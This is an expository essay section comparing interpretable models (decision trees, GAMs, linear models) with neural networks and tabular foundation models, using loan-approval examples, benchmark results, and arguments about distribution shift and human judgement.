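A tree can beat the network and still not be worth reading. If 70% of applicants repay, a clerk who approves everyone is right 70% of the time, compared with the 69% calculated earlier for staff who read a tree with an accuracy of 0.85. The tree's accuracy would have to reach about 0.87 before reading it gave better results than approving everyone.

When a computer displays the output, s is close to 1 for both models and the condition shrinks to a₁ > a₂. A less accurate tree can then do better only if people act on its output differently. Suppose staff follow 90% of the network's right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. A right output then leads to a right decision in 90% of cases, and a wrong output still leads to a right decision in 20%, so each extra point of model accuracy adds 0.7 points to accuracy in use. If the network is right 90% of the time and the tree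 89%, staff who still follow 80% of the tree's wrong outputs would have to follow 90.8% of its right ones to match the network. If the tree is right only 85% of the time, they would have to follow 94%.

### How large the gap is now

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets with a numeric outcome and seven on 79 datasets with a yes/no outcome. It limited decision trees to six levels. On numeric outcomes, the explainable boosting machine, a GAM from the InterpretML package that can include interactions between pairs of features, did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close behind. Single trees and linear models were in the lowest group.

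On yes/no outcomes, the boosting machine was only slightly ahead, and the results of most other methods overlapped. A lender might therefore do almost as well with a small tree or logistic regression as with a GAM. But Billa and colleagues could not predict which method would do best on a given yes/no dataset from its size, number of features or balance of outcomes, so the lender would have to try several. Dataset size mattered more when the outcome was a quantity. Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets and less well on larger ones. Having many features hurt the boosting machine and trees more than it hurt linear models.

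That comparison includes only interpretable methods, so it doesn't measure the gap to neural networks. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with pairwise interactions on 300 datasets, alongside neural networks and boosted trees. Without tuning its settings, the model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 on both kinds of classification. On average it did slightly better than an ordinary neural network. However, it includes a term for every pair of features, so with 20 features a reader would have to read 190 heatmaps as well as 20 curves.

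*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a systematic review of real applications, also found that the difference was modest for many tabular tasks. GAMs were particularly competitive on smaller datasets.

The strongest opaque models have since improved, especially tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which can make predictions on a new table without the usual training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version that ranks first of 37 methods on the same 300 datasets. It also leads TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, ahead of tuned networks and boosted trees.

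*TabAbax* (2026) reports TabArena results that include linear models. The results use a measure defined in *TabArena* (2025), the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's error on the same dataset. On average, the best error was 31% lower than that of tuned and combined linear models, and 19% lower than that of TabICLv2, another foundation model. For yes/no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC, so if a linear model had an AUC of 0.90, these averages would correspond to about 0.93 for the best method and 0.915 for TabICLv2.

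This conversion is rough because the averages cover several kinds of task, and an AUC is not the share of correct decisions. TabPFN-3.5 also beats TabICLv2 in most comparisons, so the lead over linear models has probably grown. A gap of this size would hardly matter to staff who calculate by hand, since nobody could work through TabPFN-3.5's 220 million parameters, but it could decide which model to use when staff see the output on a screen.

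### Many good models, some of them simple

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr give a reason to expect small gaps on many datasets. They consider the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best. They argue that if this set makes up a large share of the class, it is likely to include a simple model.

A simplified version of the argument only needs counting. Let ρ be the share of models in a large class that fit almost as well as the best one, and suppose the class contains m simple models. If the simple models are spread through the class like a random sample, the chance that at least one of them fits well is

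1 − (1 − ρ)^m

With 500 simple models, the chance is over 99% if ρ is 1%, but only about 5% if ρ is 0.01%. Noisy outcomes tend to make ρ larger. If repayment depends largely on who happens to lose their job after the loan, even the best model can't do much better than a rough one, and many models come close to it.

The random sample is the weak point, because simple models can all fail for the same reason. Every GAM without interactions will miss a pattern that depends on debt and job tenure together, however many such GAMs there are.

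A lender can't count all possible models, but it can check whether very different methods reach similar scores. Billa and colleagues' results on yes/no outcomes fit the argument in this respect, but the linear models' results on TabArena show that the simplest models often fall outside the set.

Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take a long time. Billa and colleagues tested a method that searches for the smallest accurate tree. It produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with nearly the same accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long.

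### Graded evidence and bare verdicts

Another argument for interpretable models is that they give the person more information. *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) treats the model and the person as two sensors that observe the same case. The model condenses its observations into a message, which the person combines optimally with their own observations. In this account, a black box sends only a verdict, such as "approve" or "refuse", while an interpretable model sends one of at least three levels of evidence.

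Suppose half of all applicants repay, and a model sends these messages:

| Message | Chance if the applicant will repay | Chance if not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong approve | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weak approve | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Weak refuse | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Strong refuse | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A black box would merge the first two messages into "approve" and the last two into "refuse", and its verdict would be right 80% of the time. The proof compares the two systems by their Chernoff information:

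C = −ln(the smallest value of Σ pⱼ^(1−λ) × qⱼ^λ for λ between 0 and 1)

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the chances of message j for applicants who will and won't repay. A larger C means that errors become rare faster as independent evidence about a case accumulates. The main step is an inequality for splitting one message into two:

p₁^(1−λ) × q₁^λ + p₂^(1−λ) × q₂^λ ≤ (p₁ + p₂)^(1−λ) × (q₁ + q₂)^λ

The left side is smaller unless both new messages favour repayment equally strongly. Splitting messages therefore lowers the sum and raises C. In the example, the sum falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and C rises from 0.22 to 0.30. Varshney and colleagues then add the person's own information as a separate term. This is an approximation, since the two terms can reach their minimum at different values of λ. The order of the two systems stays the same, though, because the finer message lowers the sum at every λ.

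Varshney and colleagues conclude that the person makes fewer errors with the graded message. But C describes a long run of evidence, and for a single loan the person may do no better. Suppose the loan officer phones the applicant's employer, and the call goes well for 70% of applicants who will repay and 30% of those who won't. "Approve" is four times as likely for an applicant who will repay as for one who won't, which outweighs a bad call, so an officer who sees only the verdict always follows it and is right 80% of the time. "Weak approve" is only twice as likely, and a bad call outweighs it. An officer with the graded message therefore follows the call in the weak cases and is right 81.5% of the time. If the call instead went well for 60% of applicants who will repay and 40% of those who won't, it would outweigh neither message, and both officers would be right 80% of the time.

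The proof also assumes that the officer's information is independent of the model's once we know whether the applicant will repay. In practice the employer may only confirm how long the applicant has worked there, which the model has already counted. Suppose that in the weak cases the call is then as likely to go well as badly, whether or not the applicant will repay. An officer who mistakes the call for new evidence counts the same fact twice. That officer will be right in half of the weak cases and 72.5% of all cases, and would have done better with only the model's verdict. An officer who used information perfectly would avoid this mistake, because they could always ignore the extra detail.

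An opaque model can also send graded evidence, which is the larger difficulty. The loan network gives the applicant a probability of 0.36, which is more informative than "refuse". Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't separate an interpretable model from a black box that reports its score in levels. The depth-2 loan tree has four endpoints and can send at most four levels, so by this measure the network could be more useful to staff. The proof also assumes that both kinds of model have the same underlying accuracy. It is therefore a good argument for showing staff a probability, whichever model produces it. An interpretable model might still help by showing which facts it has already counted, but the proof doesn't cover this.

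### Few interactions between features

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy on datasets where interactions among many features dominate.

On real tabular data, interactions between pairs of features seem to be enough. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a model with only single-feature terms did worse than one with pairs, but adding terms for three or more features did not significantly improve results in early trials. A reader may therefore need some heatmaps, but rarely anything more complicated. *BAM* also makes the pairwise terms easier to read by restricting each one to a single smooth hill or dip. With this restriction, the model came close to the accuracy of GAMs with unrestricted pairs on six benchmarks.

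Under the break-even condition, a small drop in how often people read a model correctly can cancel the accuracy gained by adding pairwise interactions. Suppose a GAM without interactions is right 86% of the time and people read it correctly 80% of the time. Adding interactions, shown as heatmaps, raises the model's accuracy to 88%. If people read the new model correctly less than about 78% of the time, staff who work out the output by hand will make worse decisions with it than with the simpler one. If software displays the output, the heatmaps add no calculation errors and the lender can keep them.

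Decision trees can represent interactions between features because every path combines several conditions. A short tree can do well when two or three features interact sharply and the rest matter little. A tree needs many more splits to follow a smooth trend, such as a risk that rises steadily with debt.

### Data that change after training

Lenders train models on past loans and use them on future ones. A flexible model may learn details of the past that no longer hold, and Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when a linear model then predicts better. They split the true relationship into a linear part, which stays the same, and a nonlinear part, which is g_s in the training data and g_t in the new conditions. An ideal linear model misses all of g_t, so its extra squared error is the average of g_t². An ideal flexible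 model carries g_s into the new conditions, so its extra error is the average of (g_t − g_s)². The linear model does better when

average of (g_s × g_t) / average of g_s² < ½

In the simplest case, the nonlinear pattern keeps its shape and only its strength changes. If 40% of it survives, the linear model's extra error is 0.4² = 0.16 and the flexible model's is 0.6² = 0.36, in units of the average of g_s². If 60% survives, the two errors are reversed. With limited training data, the flexible model's larger estimation error can raise the share of the pattern that must survive for it to do better. For example, if its estimation error exceeds the linear model's by 0.2 in the same units, this threshold rises from 50% to 60%.

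The result depends on the linear part staying the same, because a linear model is also wrong if a recession changes the effect of income itself. Leaving out the curvature only reduces accuracy if the curvature is stable. Lin and colleagues also assume that the mix of applicants stays the same, and their formula applies to predicted quantities, such as the loss on a loan, not to yes/no decisions. They advise testing models on whole periods or institutions held out from training, because models that perform equally well on a random sample of old cases can perform differently elsewhere.

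Lukas (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Epistemic Compression*, which collects comparisons from 15 fields. The article classes ten of them as shifting, meaning that conditions change over time or between places, and counts simple models as the winners in eight of the ten. But in these fields, a simple model can count as the winner because its accuracy drops less between training and new conditions, even if the complex model is still more accurate in the new conditions. The scores below are from the new conditions, except those for intensive care and credit, which are the lowest in any period. All are AUCs unless marked otherwise.

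| Prediction | Simple model | Complex model | Winner according to Lukas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.716 | 0.740 | simple |
| Hospital readmission | 0.68 | 0.65 | simple |
| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.63 | simple |
| Credit default | 0.674 | 0.671 | simple |
| Reoffending | 0.65 | 0.65 | simple |
| Income | 0.80 | 0.88 | complex |
| Stock portfolio (return relative to risk) | 0.89 | 0.54 | simple |
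| Cancer, from gene activity | 0.69 | 0.62 | simple |
| Economic forecasts | 0.82 | 0.78 | simple |
| Psychiatric deterioration | 0.71 | 0.73 | complex |

On these scores alone, the simple model does better in six of the ten pairs, the complex model does better in three, and one pair is tied. Some of the pairs also provide little evidence about neural networks. The portfolio row, for instance, compares dividing money equally among stocks with calculating an optimal mix.

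In the intensive care example, Lukas trained a neural network and a logistic regression on patients from 2008 to 2014. The network's AUC fell from 0.954 in the training period to 0.760 in 2017–2019, while the logistic regression's rose from 0.733 to 0.739. A hospital would still have ranked its patients better with the network. Lukas measures the drop from the training score, so part of it may be overfitting that would have appeared even if conditions hadn't changed. The logistic regression also used nine features chosen by experts, while the network used every numeric feature available.

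The credit example is better evidence for simpler models. Lukas trained models on 75,088 loans from 2011–2012 and tested them on 668,651 loans from 2015–2016. The score of a transformer, a type of neural network, fell from 0.720 to 0.681. The score of a logistic regression with eight features rose by 0.020 to at least 0.694, since it never scored below 0.674. The simpler model was therefore steadier, and more accurate on the later loans. Boosted trees started with a score similar to the transformer's and lost only 0.020, so they probably did about as well as the logistic regression.

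Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared drops in accuracy between the additive model and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. They chose a connected region of cases that would be hard to predict, removed it from the training data, and tested the models on it. They built such tests for 40 datasets and kept 22, leaving out those on which both models failed or both still did very well. The additive model's score fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22. Its average advantage was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, but two datasets account for most of that, and the median was 0.12. The additive model may have done better because a smooth curve can continue sensibly across a gap in the data. The test doesn't show how neural networks would do, and a real recession doesn't remove the region that is hardest to predict.

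Decision trees may be less robust than additive models. When Billa and colleagues trained models on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested them on the remaining quarter, decision trees fell in the rankings, while boosting machines and symbolic regression stayed near the top. A tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training cases at the end of a path, so it cannot predict a value higher than any in its training data.

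Large networks can still do well when conditions change. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on data from later periods and from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that tuned and combined neural networks score highest on these tests, and that TabPFN-3.5 comes close overall and matches them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. The comparison includes boosted trees but no GAMs or single trees, so it doesn't show whether an interpretable model would have done better.

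Even a widely used model can perform badly, so a lender that buys one has another reason to test it on its own applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used sepsis model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Being able to read a model may help explain such a failure, but the researchers found this one by comparing the model's alerts with patients' outcomes.

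### Facts the model doesn't have

The loan officer who knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month could use that knowledge to improve on any of the three loan models. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) ask how much such information is worth in general. In their theory, a model sees the same fixed list of facts about everyone, while a human evaluator sees fewer facts but can learn the ones that matter most for a particular person. They define the value of context as the most that a person could expect to gain from this tailoring.

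Under the paper's assumptions, the value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows. If nobody knows in advance which unusual facts matter, and each could change the meaning of the others, knowing a handful of them rarely changes a correct prediction much. Anyone who benefits from an accurate evaluation should then prefer the model that sees more facts. If the human sees 10% of the facts and the model 90%, this result can hold with as few as 14 facts.

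A new job is the kind of exception Iakovlev and Liang allow for, because everyone knows beforehand that income matters for repayment. Their theory also leaves out facts the model can never have, for example because of privacy rules, and it assumes that human evaluators draw correct conclusions from what they learn. It shows that considering special circumstances helps less on average than people tend to think, but it doesn't rule out large gains in particular cases.

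Private knowledge also doesn't automatically favour a model that people can read. Suppose the new job pays $60,000. The loan tree doesn't use income when the debt is above $15,000, so an officer who reads it can see that the raise doesn't affect the refusal. The GAM's income curve is flat above $40,000, so the officer can also see that the raise adds nothing. With the network, the officer can enter the new salary and zero years in the job without understanding how the network works, and the score rises from −0.58 to +0.46, which means "approve".

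Reading the model becomes more useful when the officer knows something the model wasn't given, such as a relative's promise to cover missed payments. The officer must judge how much weight to give it and whether the model has already counted it indirectly. Suppose this happens with 5% of applicants, and the model is wrong about half of them. Using the knowledge perfectly would add 2.5 points to accuracy in use. If staff did this with a clear model but corrected only 40% of the errors with an opaque one, the clear model would gain 1.5 points relative to the opaque one. That would make up for a one-point gap in model accuracy but not a two-point gap.

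The available evidence doesn't show that staff would correct the model's errors. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the two-feature model's weights could tell that it didn't use the number of bedrooms, but they corrected its price for the apartment with three bathrooms less than people who had the black box. Loan officers know more about borrowers than the public knows about apartment prices, so a similar experiment with officers could turn out differently.

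### Images and language

Simple models are unlikely to match neural networks on photographs, speech or ordinary text. Lukas lists an accuracy of 0.91 for a neural network and 0.58 for an older method on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In machine translation, a neural network scored 42 and an older method 28 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. Even the older methods in these comparisons are far too large for a person to work through.

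Trees and GAMs are easy to read on loan data because income, debt and job tenure already mean something, but a single pixel doesn't. A tree could test whether one pixel is brighter than a threshold, and anyone could follow that test, but its result would change if the photographer moved the camera slightly. The same is partly true of words, whose effect depends on the words around them. Giving up accuracy to use a simpler model on such data may not even make its output easier to predict. People could barely guess the output of the linear text classifier, even after they had trained with its word weights.

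People can use a simple model on images if someone first turns each picture into a few meaningful measurements, such as the width and outline of a tumour. A doctor could then follow a short decision tree that uses those measurements, but any error in measuring the tumour would carry through to the tree's output. If a neural network does the measuring, the doctor can check each step of the tree and still not know why the network gave a width of 12 millimetres.
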